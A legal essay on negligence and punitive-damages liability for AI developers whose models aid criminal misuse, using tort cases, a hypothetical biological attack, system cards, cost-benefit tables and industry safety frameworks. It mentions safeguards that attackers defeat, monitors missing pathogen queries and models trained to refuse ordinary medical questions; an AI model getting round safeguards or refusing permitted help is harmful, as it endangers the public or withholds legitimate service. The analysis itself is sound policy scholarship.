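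In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA* (1996), Judge David Russell accepted that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to infer that ICI could foresee the possibility of such a bomb, but ruled that this was "not the level of foreseeability" required. The plaintiffs alleged that ICI had sold explosive-grade material labelled as fertiliser, and that the bombers had bought it under a false name at a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. Russell thought these facts made the crime harder to foresee, because the typical customer at a Kansas cooperative is a farmer. He wrote that ICI would have had more reason to expect trouble if it had sold the same material as explosive in New York or Washington.

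The result is slightly odd, since the plaintiffs were complaining partly about the mislabelling. Still, it shows that a judge may look for some reason to expect the crime from these sales to these buyers, beyond a general warning. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, upheld the dismissal in 1998, in a passage that the Third Circuit quoted and followed.

### When a crime is the risk

The plaintiffs in Oklahoma also tried the last step of the argument. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), if a defendant was careless because a third party was likely to act in a certain way, that act does not free the defendant from liability, even if it is criminal. Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third), which expresses a similar idea more simply, conduct can lack reasonable care because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. For example, a locksmith who fits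 a useless lock can't avoid liability for a theft by pointing out that a burglar committed it.

The rule is somewhat circular, because it helps plaintiffs only if a reasonable person would have guarded against the crime, which is much of what they are trying to prove. In the Oklahoma case, Russell found that the risk of a bombing was "so slight that reasonable persons" in ICI's position would disregard it, so there was no crime that ICI should have guarded against. He also held that the bombing was independent of ICI's conduct, because selling a substance does not invite people to use it as a weapon.

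The developer in the example case would find it harder to call the risk slight enough to ignore, because it built safeguards against biological misuse and arranged for outsiders to test them. The only purpose of these precautions is to stop people who would misuse the model. ICI, as the plaintiffs described it, had taken no such precautions, so its conduct didn't suggest that it thought a reasonable company should. The developer could reply that it was being more careful than it had to be, but it would then be disputing how much care was due while conceding that it had this sort of criminal in mind.

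In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in New York, accepted reasoning of this kind. Victims of the 2001 attacks and their families had sued the airlines, airport security companies and Boeing, among others. The airlines argued that they owed no duty to people on the ground and that nobody could have foreseen terrorists using passenger planes as missiles. Hellerstein refused to dismiss the claims. He accepted that terrorists might not have deliberately flown planes into buildings before, but reasoned that a crash that killed people on the ground was a foreseeable consequence of letting hijackers take control. Passengers were already screened because of this general danger.

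Boeing may be the closest comparison for an AI developer, since it made a product and did not choose who boarded. The plaintiffs alleged that its cockpit doors were too weak to keep intruders out. Hellerstein declined to rule at that stage that the hijackers' crimes had broken the chain of causation, because a cockpit takeover was the kind of event a stronger door might have prevented. The safeguards in the example case have a similar function, and the developer had more control than Boeing because it ran the model on its own servers and could have closed the attacker's account at any time.

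The decision has limits as a precedent. Hellerstein was a trial judge deciding only whether the claims could proceed, and almost all of them later settled, so no jury decided whether the airlines or Boeing had been careless. Hijackings were also a familiar crime by 2001, and federal rules already required airlines to screen passengers, whereas nobody has yet carried out a catastrophic biological attack with a language model's help. The developer therefore has a better claim to surprise than the fertiliser companies, which won even though the danger had been known for decades before the bombings.

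A California developer would probably emphasise the lack of earlier attacks. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman who had been raped at her workplace in a shopping centre argued that its owners should have hired security guards. The state's supreme court disagreed. It held that landlords must hire guards only if violent crime is highly foreseeable, which a plaintiff can rarely show without similar past crimes. But the court weighed foreseeability against burden, so a less burdensome precaution requires less foreseeability. Letting outside testers finish testing that the developer has already arranged is much less burdensome than paying for guards indefinitely, though it could become a heavy burden if it delayed the release for months.

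The example case looks more like the September 11 litigation than the fertiliser cases. The developer kept control of the model, its safeguards were meant to stop criminals, and it had published its own finding months before the attack, whereas the warning to ICI's employees was about twenty years old. A California judge would not have to follow any of these decisions, and a judge who saw the model mainly as an ingredient could easily prefer *Arcadian*. The choice would be much closer if the developer had released the weights, because it would then have had as little control over the attacker as the fertiliser companies had over their buyers.

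### Warnings about one user

From all the warnings discussed so far, a developer could learn only that somebody might misuse its model, not who. Russell treated this distinction as important when he noted that ICI had no reason to know of any criminal tendencies among the cooperative's customers. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may know much more about its customers, and plaintiffs in recent suits have tried to rely on that.

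In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco. She alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her while the chatbot encouraged his delusions. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by her lawyers, Edelson PC, OpenAI deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for activity in a category called "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day, telling him it had carefully reviewed the case. The next day it apologised, told him the deactivation had been a mistake and restored his access.

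On 13 November, Doe reported him to OpenAI by name and explained that he was using ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says that she heard nothing more and that his threats got worse. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court later found him incompetent to stand trial.

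These are Doe's allegations, and OpenAI may have a different account of the review, but they show how notice about one person changes a case. Doe's leading claim is negligent entrustment, the claim people bring against someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains Doe's theory that OpenAI had to take reasonable care in deciding whether to restore access for users it knew or should have known were likely to be dangerous. A system card might show that OpenAI expected some users to misuse its product, but it could not prove what OpenAI knew or should have known about this particular user, which Doe has to show.

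Of the two warnings Doe describes, her own report to OpenAI concerned stalking and harassment, the harm she says she suffered, but she can't use it to prove notice before 13 November. The account flag came earlier, but its label refers to weapons that could kill many people, a different kind of harm from stalking. Her lawyers try to connect the flag to the stalking through the later criminal charges. A jury might well think that someone flagged for planning mass violence is dangerous to those around him, but the defence could say that the flag was for something that never happened.

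The evidence about the flag is also incomplete. Edelson PC acknowledge in a footnote that Doe does not have direct access to the chat logs, and much of her account comes from emails that the user copied to her. In the introduction to the complaint, they allege that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when an employee reviewed and restored it. Later they explain that Doe learned of these titles from a screenshot the user sent on about 25 September, almost four weeks after the review. Unless the logs show that the conversations existed in August, the titles can't prove what the reviewer knew.

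The suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, depend on the same kind of evidence. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had internal warnings about the shooter before the attack. If those warnings concerned violence, they would match the harm more closely than the notice in Doe's case did.

OpenAI's best general answer in cases like these may be that a flag does not prove it knew of a danger. An automated classifier that scans millions of conversations will flag many novelists, students and anxious people, and a human reviewer who clears an account has at least looked at it. If every flag counted as notice of danger, a developer could protect itself only by banning everyone its software flagged. That answer is weaker where one reviewer first upheld the ban, as Doe alleges, and another then lifted it without explaining why.

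In the example case, the plaintiffs would ask for the attacker's account records as soon as discovery began. If the developer's monitors had flagged him repeatedly and nobody acted, the plaintiffs would hardly need the system card to prove notice. If the monitors had never flagged him, the developer could deny knowing about him in particular. But the plaintiffs would then ask why the monitors had missed weeks of questions about a pathogen, and whether the outside testers would have found the same gap.

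Edelson PC also point out that OpenAI had never disclosed the "Mass Casualty Weapons" category in a system card or any other public safety document. They infer that such content must be common on ChatGPT. The inference is weak, since a company may monitor for something rare because the harm would be severe. But the omission shows that published documents can understate what a developer is monitoring, and that a plaintiff who reads only the system card may miss the best evidence of notice.

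### Hindsight

Jurors already know about the attack when they hear a system card read at trial, which exposes them to hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski measured the effect of this bias on negligence judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent said it should. Other participants read similar evidence presented as a trial held after a flood, and 57 percent found the city negligent for not having taken the precaution. A third group also learned of the flood but was instructed to beware of hindsight, and the instruction made no significant difference.

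A dated risk assessment only partly corrects for hindsight. It records what the developer thought before anyone was hurt, so jurors who read that the developer had considered biological attacks by novices don't have to guess whether the idea would have occurred to a reasonable person in its position. A developer that had honestly missed the danger could also use its assessment to show that.

The experiment suggests that the document would help jurors less in judging how likely the attack was. Kamin and Rachlinski gave both groups parallel evidence about the risk as it stood before the flood, and those who knew the outcome still rated the flood as more probable. Jurors reading a system card would also know the outcome. The plaintiffs' lawyers would have picked out the paragraph describing the risk that came true, and jurors would have little reason to dwell on the dangers elsewhere in a long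 document that never materialised.

The study is limited because its participants judged a flood rather than a crime and did not deliberate as a jury does. But the judges in the World Trade Center case seem to have had a similar worry about jurors. At oral argument, the trial judge said he couldn't believe a jury would award the Port Authority nothing on those facts, and he then dismissed the suit before a jury could hear it. The Third Circuit explained the remark as speculation about a likely verdict, not a view that the claim had a legal basis.

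A developer that wants its risk assessment to limit jurors' hindsight bias would do better to estimate the probability of harm and explain its reasoning than to call the risk "low". A juror who reads "low" after an attack has to decide what the word meant, and the attack will influence the answer. A figure such as one in ten thousand would be harder to reinterpret, but it would also give plaintiffs a number to multiply by the size of the harm.

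## Whether releasing a model with a known risk is unreasonable

If a developer estimated a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a catastrophe causing $200 billion in damage, the expected loss (damage multiplied by probability) would be $20 million. That figure alone would not prove that the developer was careless. Every large car maker can foresee that people will die in its cars next year, yet selling cars is not negligent. Foreseeability establishes only that a reasonable person would have considered the risk. To prove breach, plaintiffs must also show that a reasonable person would have responded to it, such as by adding a safeguard, delaying the release or not releasing the model.

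### Weighing the risk against the burden

The best-known test of what a reasonable person would have done comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore since the previous day, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the loss. Judge Learned Hand said this depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A person who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand concluded, without putting a figure on any of the three, that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours.

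Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts lists the same three factors (the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the burden of precautions) as primary, so a court may also weigh others. California's jury instruction on negligence contains no formula and leaves the lawyers to argue about risk and burden.

### A worked example

Ramakrishnan uses a numerical example to discuss incentives, but it also shows how the test works. A developer faces a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage, and it can reduce that probability by adopting one of three safety regimes. The last column of the table assumes that the developer has only $5 billion and would lose all of it in a catastrophe.

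| Safety regime | Total cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The test applies to each step separately, because a set of precautions can be worth its total cost even when the last step is not. The basic regime removes $2 billion of expected harm for $10 million. Moving from basic to advanced removes another $1 billion for another $40 million, and moving to comprehensive removes another $800 million for another $150 million. Each step is worth much more than it costs, so a developer that stopped at the advanced regime would be negligent even though it had cut the risk by three quarters.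 A developer with the comprehensive regime would still be running a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, but it would be negligent only if some further precaution was worth its cost, or if the benefits of releasing the model did not justify the remaining $200 million of expected harm.

A developer that cannot pay for the damage has much less reason to take these steps. Under strict liability, the basic regime would cost this developer $10 million and save it $50 million in expected losses. But the advanced regime would cost another $40 million and save it only another $25 million, and the comprehensive regime would cost another $150 million and save it only another $20 million. If it considered only its own money, it would stop at the basic regime and leave everyone else with nearly all of the $2 billion in expected harm.

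Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company a better incentive than strict liability does, because a jury might excuse it if it had been careful enough. He is right, but by his own figures the improvement is modest. A company with the basic regime has an expected loss of $50 million, so even a guarantee of escaping liability would save it only $50 million, while the comprehensive regime costs $190 million more than the basic one. The company might pay for the advanced regime, but only if it expected a jury to accept that as enough. If victims could always prove their case against a careless developer, the comprehensive regime would become the company's cheapest choice once it had about $30 billion to lose, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

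None of this would excuse the developer in court. Jurors deciding breach would compare the cost of a precaution with the harm to everyone. An internal memo in which the company counted only its own losses would be excellent evidence for the plaintiffs.

### What a risk assessment can supply

Developers seldom publish figures that would fit into this calculation. Severity is the easiest input to find, because developers define their capability thresholds in terms of very serious harm. Probability is much harder, because a catastrophe like the one in the example case requires somebody to want to carry out an attack, choose this model, get past its safeguards, get help from it that makes a real difference, and succeed. A system card contains evidence about the safeguards and the help, but hardly any about how many people will try. If the true figure for each of the five steps could be three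 times higher or lower than the best guess, the overall probability could be more than 200 times too high or too low.

The published documents also mostly omit the burden of taking precautions. Plaintiffs would look for it in launch plans, revenue forecasts and the outside testers' contract. They would also need evidence of how much a particular precaution would have reduced the risk. Tests of a model with and without a safeguard provide some of this evidence, but only for the attacks the testers tried.

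Plaintiffs may not need precise figures when the possible harm is so large. A $10 million precaution against a $200 billion harm is worth taking if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 20,000. The starting risk in Ramakrishnan's example could be 200 times smaller, at one in 10,000, and a basic regime that halved it would still break even. But the estimate produced by the five steps above could be off by roughly that factor of 200, so honest experts could disagree about whether even the cheapest precaution was required.

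The developer could also object that this reasoning would justify almost any precaution if the imagined harm were big enough. Courts do not take the reasoning that far. The judge in the Oklahoma City case thought the risk of a bombing too slight to require precautions, although the possible harm was enormous. A developer that had built safeguards against an attack would find it harder to argue that the risk was too slight to guard against.

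In the example case, the precaution is finishing the outside test, which would have reduced the risk only if the testers had found something and the developer had acted on it. Suppose finishing would have cost $5 million in delay, the testers had a one in ten chance of finding a serious flaw, and fixing the flaw would have lowered the probability of a $200 billion attack by one in 2,000. On these numbers, all of which the developer could dispute, the test would have been worth $10 million, twice its cost.

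Technical disputes like this are one reason to doubt that AI safety should be left to the courts. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they did not intend. Courts can hear from experts, as they do in cases about drugs and aircraft, but in AI cases most people with the relevant expertise work for the defendant or its competitors.

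### Superior knowledge

Reasonable care is an objective standard, so a developer can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what a competent developer knows. Choi writes that an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know the commonly used techniques, but neither would have to adopt research too new to be established practice. He compares them to drivers, who are held to the same standard whether they race professionally or have just passed their test.

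Under section 12 of the Restatement (Third), jurors also take superior skill or knowledge into account. A racing driver who could easily have steered out of a skid might be careless for failing to, even if an ordinary driver would not be.

Suppose two developers release similar models, and only the first has discovered a simple trick that defeats the safeguards. Jurors would ask what a reasonable developer would do after making that discovery, and doing nothing would be hard to defend. The first developer could not excuse itself by pointing out that the second had released its model too. Superior knowledge can also reduce the burden of taking precautions, which jurors weigh against the risk. A developer that has already built and tested a better safeguard can't argue that designing one would have been too difficult.

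A small company that adapts another developer's model would have to know what a reasonable company doing that kind of work would know, including what the original developer had published, but not everything that developer had learned in private testing.

Section 12 gives some advantage to developers that avoid learning about their models, because plaintiffs would find it easier to prove what a developer ignored than what it would have discovered by investigating. The duty to find out how likely an injury is limits that advantage.

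### When no known precaution would have worked

In all these examples, the developer could have made the model safer. Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence fails when the developer could not have done so. Ramakrishnan quotes him as saying that some harms come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", and in those cases no court can name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

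The argument relies on a distinction economists draw between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long route to a grocery store because it is prettier than the short one. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk for very little benefit, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing it. In Weil's view, deciding to release a frontier model is like choosing the detour. A court would examine how carefully the developer released the model, but not whether it should have released it at all. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm whether or not it had been careful, so the developer would have to consider the risk before going ahead.

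Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large residual risk can itself be careless, whatever economists call the decision. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a suit over a diet drug, in which Pennsylvania's supreme court described a drug company's duty as a continuum from giving a warning to not selling the drug. He also quotes Lord Reid in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a ball from a cricket ground while she was in the road. Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there.

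These cases support the principle, but they are less helpful to a plaintiff suing an AI developer. The cricket club won because balls reached the road so rarely that the risk was not substantial. The Pennsylvania court was describing a drug "too harmful to be used by anyone", and few people would say that of a model that millions use harmlessly. The Restatement (Third) also accepts that when a plaintiff claims it was negligent merely to make a product, a judge might decide that the maker owed no duty.

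The comparison with driving is more persuasive. Judges tolerate the scenic detour because nearly everyone accepts that people drive for pleasure, but Ramakrishnan doesn't think people similarly accept the release of a system that may behave dangerously in ways its maker cannot prevent. Choi likewise thinks a developer would probably remain responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, even if the developer could not have foreseen the specific harm.

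Ramakrishnan adds that he has found no AI developer that defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. They have all claimed that they took reasonable precautions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the suits so far concern chatbots and vulnerable users, where some precautions are fairly obvious and a developer would gain little by claiming that none existed.

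Weil's argument also depends on a developer having only two options, releasing a model or withholding it. In practice, a developer can release the model only to vetted users, or give it first to the people who run critical computer systems so they have time to find and fix weaknesses before anyone else gets access. A developer that doesn't know how to remove a dangerous ability can still restrict who uses the model, so a court looking for a reasonable precaution would usually find one. Weil's argument is therefore weakest for the risks that developers describe in their own system cards. It is stronger for dangers that nobody suspected, because a developer has no reason to restrict access over a risk it doesn't know about.

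In the example case, the plaintiffs can point to a known precaution, finishing the test. They would need Ramakrishnan's argument if the testers would have found nothing more. They would then have to argue that the developer already knew enough to keep the model from the public, or at least to restrict its help with biology to people it had vetted.

### The developer's reasons for releasing

The developer would first answer that its model does a great deal of good. Much of that good goes to people who never pay the developer, such as a patient whose doctor uses the model to reach the right diagnosis. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer which had to pay for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit would withhold useful abilities. If it were liable every time someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, for example, it would train the model to refuse ordinary questions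 about medicines. A strict filter on biology also withholds useful help, because it may stop one attacker while obstructing thousands of students and researchers. Jurors can count what those people lose as part of the burden.

But the relevant benefit is the one the precaution would have sacrificed. The developer in the example case has to justify releasing its model when it did, not the model's existence, and the model would have been almost as useful to doctors if they had received it a month later. The social benefit is therefore a much better defence to the claim that the developer should never have released the model than to the claim that it should have finished the test.

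A judge might decide the case on its wider consequences before a jury heard it. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a worker said that he had caught Covid-19 at work and passed it to his wife, who became seriously ill. California's Supreme Court accepted that this kind of harm was foreseeable but held that employers had no duty to prevent it, partly because it thought such a duty would harm the community. Seven years earlier, in *Kesner*, the same court had held that employers did have a duty to protect workers' households from asbestos. An AI developer would argue that its technology is more like ordinary work in a pandemic, which society needs to continue, than like asbestos. Ramakrishnan, who cites *Kuciemba*, thinks that judges may often need to dismiss claims about misuse at an early stage, though he calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse.

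The developer could also rely on its safeguards, which reduce the probability of harm and are themselves evidence of care. In its December 2025 trends report, as quoted by Ramakrishnan, AISI found that the best-protected models took longer and more sophisticated attacks to break for some kinds of malicious request, which helps the developer. But AISI also found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a developer that has read the report can't treat the failure of a safeguard as a surprise. Reasonable care probably includes planning for that failure, such as by watching for accounts that keep asking about pathogens.

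The developer's last main argument is that holding back one model does little good if attackers can use another. Ramakrishnan notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2026 that the company's powerful new hacking model was "not a special model". Clark expected other companies to match it soon and open models from China to do so within a year and a half. If he was right, a comparable release in 2028 might add almost no risk, but the first company to release a model with such an ability could hardly use this defence.

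The court would therefore need to know what else was available on the day of release and how well protected it was. A rival model with the same abilities but much better safeguards would not serve an attacker as well. If courts accept the argument too readily, each of several careless developers could also excuse itself by pointing to the others.

### Whether a system card is a warning

A developer might claim that it warned the public by publishing its system card. Warnings count as precautions in many product cases, because they let users avoid a danger or decide to accept it. In some states, courts presume that a person who received an adequate warning would have followed it.

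This reasoning fails when the user is the attacker. Warning him that the model could help reproduce a pathogen does not make him more careful, and it may tell him which model to use. The people he injures may never have heard of the model, and even if they had read the card, they could not have refused the risk or done much to protect themselves. The developer therefore could not plausibly say that they had consented to it.

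A published warning is more valuable when it reaches people who can act on it. A hospital that learns of a model's hacking abilities may be able to update its software in time, and a public health agency can prepare for a biological attack, though not as quickly. The developer would have a reasonable argument if it had told such people what to look for and given them time to respond. A general statement in a long document, published on the day of release, would help its case much less. It would still show that the developer was open about the danger, but that is more helpful against a demand for punitive damages than against a claim of negligence.

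### When knowledge supports punitive damages

Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages, which exist to punish and deter, must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, as Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains. That standard is considerably higher than the one for negligence, which the plaintiff must show only to be more likely than not. Malice includes despicable conduct by a defendant who wilfully and consciously disregards other people's safety, even if the defendant did not want to hurt anyone.

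In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), Justice Richardson of California's Supreme Court wrote that a drunk driver may act with malice if the circumstances show "a conscious disregard of the probable dangerous consequences". *Woolstrum v. Mailloux*, a case about straying cattle, quotes the same court's later three-part version of the rule. The defendant must have known of the consequences of its conduct, those consequences must have been probable injuries, and the defendant must have deliberately failed to avoid them.

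A developer would emphasise the word "probable". If it had honestly estimated the risk at one in ten thousand, it could say that it thought an injury possible but never probable. The plaintiffs could answer that most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, so the court can't have meant that an injury must be more likely than not. It is uncertain how unlikely an injury can be and still count as probable. But a danger that thousands of drivers create every night is easier to call probable than a catastrophe that has never happened.

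The plaintiffs would probably rely most on *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). Justice Tamura described how a 1972 Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely and permanently disfigured. Ford's own crash tests had shown before the Pinto went on sale that its fuel tank was weak, and changes costing about $15 a car would have made the car much safer. Senior managers knew about the tests but sold it without the changes to save money.

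The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the appeal court upheld that amount as reasonable for a company worth about $8 billion.

The example case resembles *Grimshaw* in that the developer's own tests had revealed the danger, a fairly cheap precaution was available, and somebody decided not to complete it. But the developer published its finding and built safeguards, whereas Ford sold the car without telling buyers what its tests had found. A model's knowledge of biology is also useful, while the weakness in the Pinto's fuel tank helped no one. California has since made punitive damages harder to win, adding requirements of despicable conduct and clear and convincing evidence in 1987.

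The plaintiffs must also connect the decision to someone senior. Under section 3294, an employer is not liable for punitive damages over an employee's malice unless an officer, director or managing agent was personally guilty of it, approved it, or knowingly employed a dangerous person. A system card shows what the company knew, but not who ended the outside test or what that person had been told. If the emails showed that an executive had read a warning from the testers and stopped them to meet a launch date, the plaintiffs would have a serious claim to punitive damages. The developer might be negligent without having consciously disregarded anyone's safety if the emails instead showed that a manager had carelessly but sincerely thought the remaining tests were redundant.

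Arguing that no precaution would have worked is also dangerous for a developer that knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan warns that a company would be inviting punitive damages if it defended a release by saying it had been unable to reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behaviour. It would be admitting that it knew of a serious danger, had no way to control it, and released the model anyway.

Punitive damages would do little to deter the largest catastrophes. A company with $5 billion that already owes its victims $200 billion in compensation has nothing more to lose, and any punitive award would compete with other victims' claims. Punitive damages are a stronger deterrent when the harm is small enough that the developer can pay for it and stay in business.

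## Whether the industry's safety frameworks set the standard of care

Jurors who cannot put a figure on the risk or the burden can look at what other developers do. Lawyers call an industry's common precaution a "custom." If most developers take a precaution, it is probably practical and affordable, and a developer that skipped it will need a reason. The plaintiffs in the example case would try to show that careful developers finish testing their safeguards before they release a model, and the developer would try to show that its practice was normal.

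### What custom proves

Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third), following a custom is evidence of care, and departing from one in a way that increases risk is evidence of breach, but neither is conclusive.

Learned Hand gave the best-known reason for this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Tugs without radio receivers had missed reports of an approaching storm, and the coal barges they were towing sank. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) note in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that some tug crews carried radios at the time and others did not. Hand still held the tug owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

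A developer can't win just by proving that its rivals' safeguards also fail. That would be easy to prove, since AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. Plaintiffs also don't have to show that most developers take a precaution. If two or three do, jurors can infer that the others could have done so.

Evidence of a real custom is still valuable. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant sued over a shower door made of ordinary glass, and New York's highest court held that jurors could hear about landlords' widespread use of shatterproof glass. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety customs as strongly probative of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu find that such a failure is rarely enough by itself to prove negligence, which is consistent with its being strong evidence.

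Medicine is the main exception, because custom there has traditionally set the standard of care. A doctor must use the skill and care that members of the profession in good standing ordinarily use, and other doctors testify about what that is. A doctor who followed accepted practice usually wins, even if jurors think the practice could have been safer.

AI developers might want courts to defer to their industry's practices as they do to doctors', since jurors are no better at judging a classifier than a surgical operation. But as Hurwitz and Lu point out, courts mostly defer in this way to professions that regulate themselves. A careless doctor can be sued and can also lose their licence, but nobody licenses the engineers who build AI models. In the cases they studied on technical standards, Hurwitz and Lu found no strong parallel to medical deference.

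The history of X-rays suggests how a custom might develop in AI. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, and many doctors at first regarded them as an interesting toy. American courts began admitting them as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only for their own legal protection. If judges start asking AI developers for outside test reports, developers may commission more of them for the same reason.

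### How courts have treated technical standards

Hurwitz and Lu reviewed 107 reported decisions from the legal database Westlaw that discussed industry or technical standards in connection with liability. The cases concern products such as forklifts, ladders and bicycle helmets. Compliance with a standard almost never decided a case in the defendant's favour, and noncompliance rarely decided one for the plaintiff. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance Co.* (2022), for example, a federal court in Georgia regarded standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as trustworthy and relevant. But the court left jurors to weigh them as one factor among several, and would not instruct them that a violation was automatically a breach.

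Parties have often fought over whether jurors should hear about a standard at all. A standard can mislead jurors if it was written for someone other than the defendant. Courts have excluded workplace safety rules from some suits against manufacturers, for instance, because the rules bind employers. An AI developer could similarly object to a standard written for the hospitals or banks that use its model.

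The survey covers only reported decisions, so it misses nearly all the cases that settled, and the authors warn that it is not comprehensive. They don't count how often each outcome occurred. They gave their case summaries and outlines to ChatGPT, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey and of the chapter on AI. They then revised the draft, but some errors remain in the footnotes. One appears to combine two unrelated cases into a third, and the article attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to both *The T.J. Hooper* and a Mississippi malpractice case. Lawyers should read the opinions before relying on any single case, but the overall finding is credible because it matches the rule in the Restatement.

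*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a suit over a partly automated car, fits the pattern. The judge let Tesla rely on an engineering standard that sorts driving systems by how much they do themselves. Tesla wanted to show that its system was at a level that requires the driver's constant attention. The jury heard about the standard and still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million, according to the Associated Press report that Hurwitz and Lu cite.

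### The claim about NIST's framework

The most prominent American standard for managing AI risk is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post by Fryc for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says in its opening summary that courts "are already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care in negligence and strict liability cases. Its conclusion similarly says that the legal system already treats such standards as the baseline for reasonable conduct. The section on litigation, however, makes only the weaker claim that courts can use them.

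The cases in the footnotes support only the weaker claim. All but one date from 1994 to 2021, before NIST's framework existed. The exception is *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot suit, which Fryc cites to show that plaintiffs are bringing product claims. The older cases establish that courts admit voluntary guidelines as evidence of reasonable care, so a court could well admit NIST's. But Fryc again goes too far in suggesting that following such standards can decide most strict liability cases. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) that jurors in design-defect cases may not hear that a product complied with industry standards. California's supreme court took a middle position in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), allowing evidence of custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether a safer design was feasible, but not to prove that the maker had been careful.

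Following NIST's framework would probably help a developer most against punitive damages. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts generally refuse to award them against defendants that complied with industry standards, because compliance suggests that the defendant did not consciously disregard the danger. Fryc lists some exceptions, including *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), in which the company had followed industry standards but knew of a remaining risk and neither fixed it nor warned about it. A developer whose risk report describes a serious remaining risk could face the same objection.

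NIST's framework may be too general to matter much to the question of breach. NIST advises organisations on how to identify, test, document and monitor risks, but a developer could follow all of that advice and still release a model whose safeguards any patient attacker could defeat. Plaintiffs who want a more specific standard would turn to the developers' own safety frameworks.

### What five developers have promised

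At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks these frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The table compares the frameworks of five leading developers as of December 2025. All five covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. The second column describes each framework's main biological threshold, and the third shows whether METR found a timetable for testing, which typically includes tests before release.

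| Developer | Biological threshold | Timetable for testing | Safeguards due | Conditions for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Yes | Tests show that realistic attackers are very unlikely to get serious help consistently | Release and development |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices | Yes | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Release and development |
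| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Yes | A written safety case shows that the risk is acceptable | Release and development |
| Meta | Based on how far the model uniquely enables an attack that could be catastrophic | Yes | Enough to reduce the risk to "moderate" | Release and development |
| xAI | Numerical scores on tests | None listed | Several layers, aimed at the critical steps of an attack | Release only |

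The developers' frameworks agree only in general terms. Each developer says it will look for dangerous abilities and describes safeguards against their misuse. Four of the five had a timetable for testing. A company that released a very capable model without testing its biological abilities at all would have trouble naming a reputable competitor that did the same.

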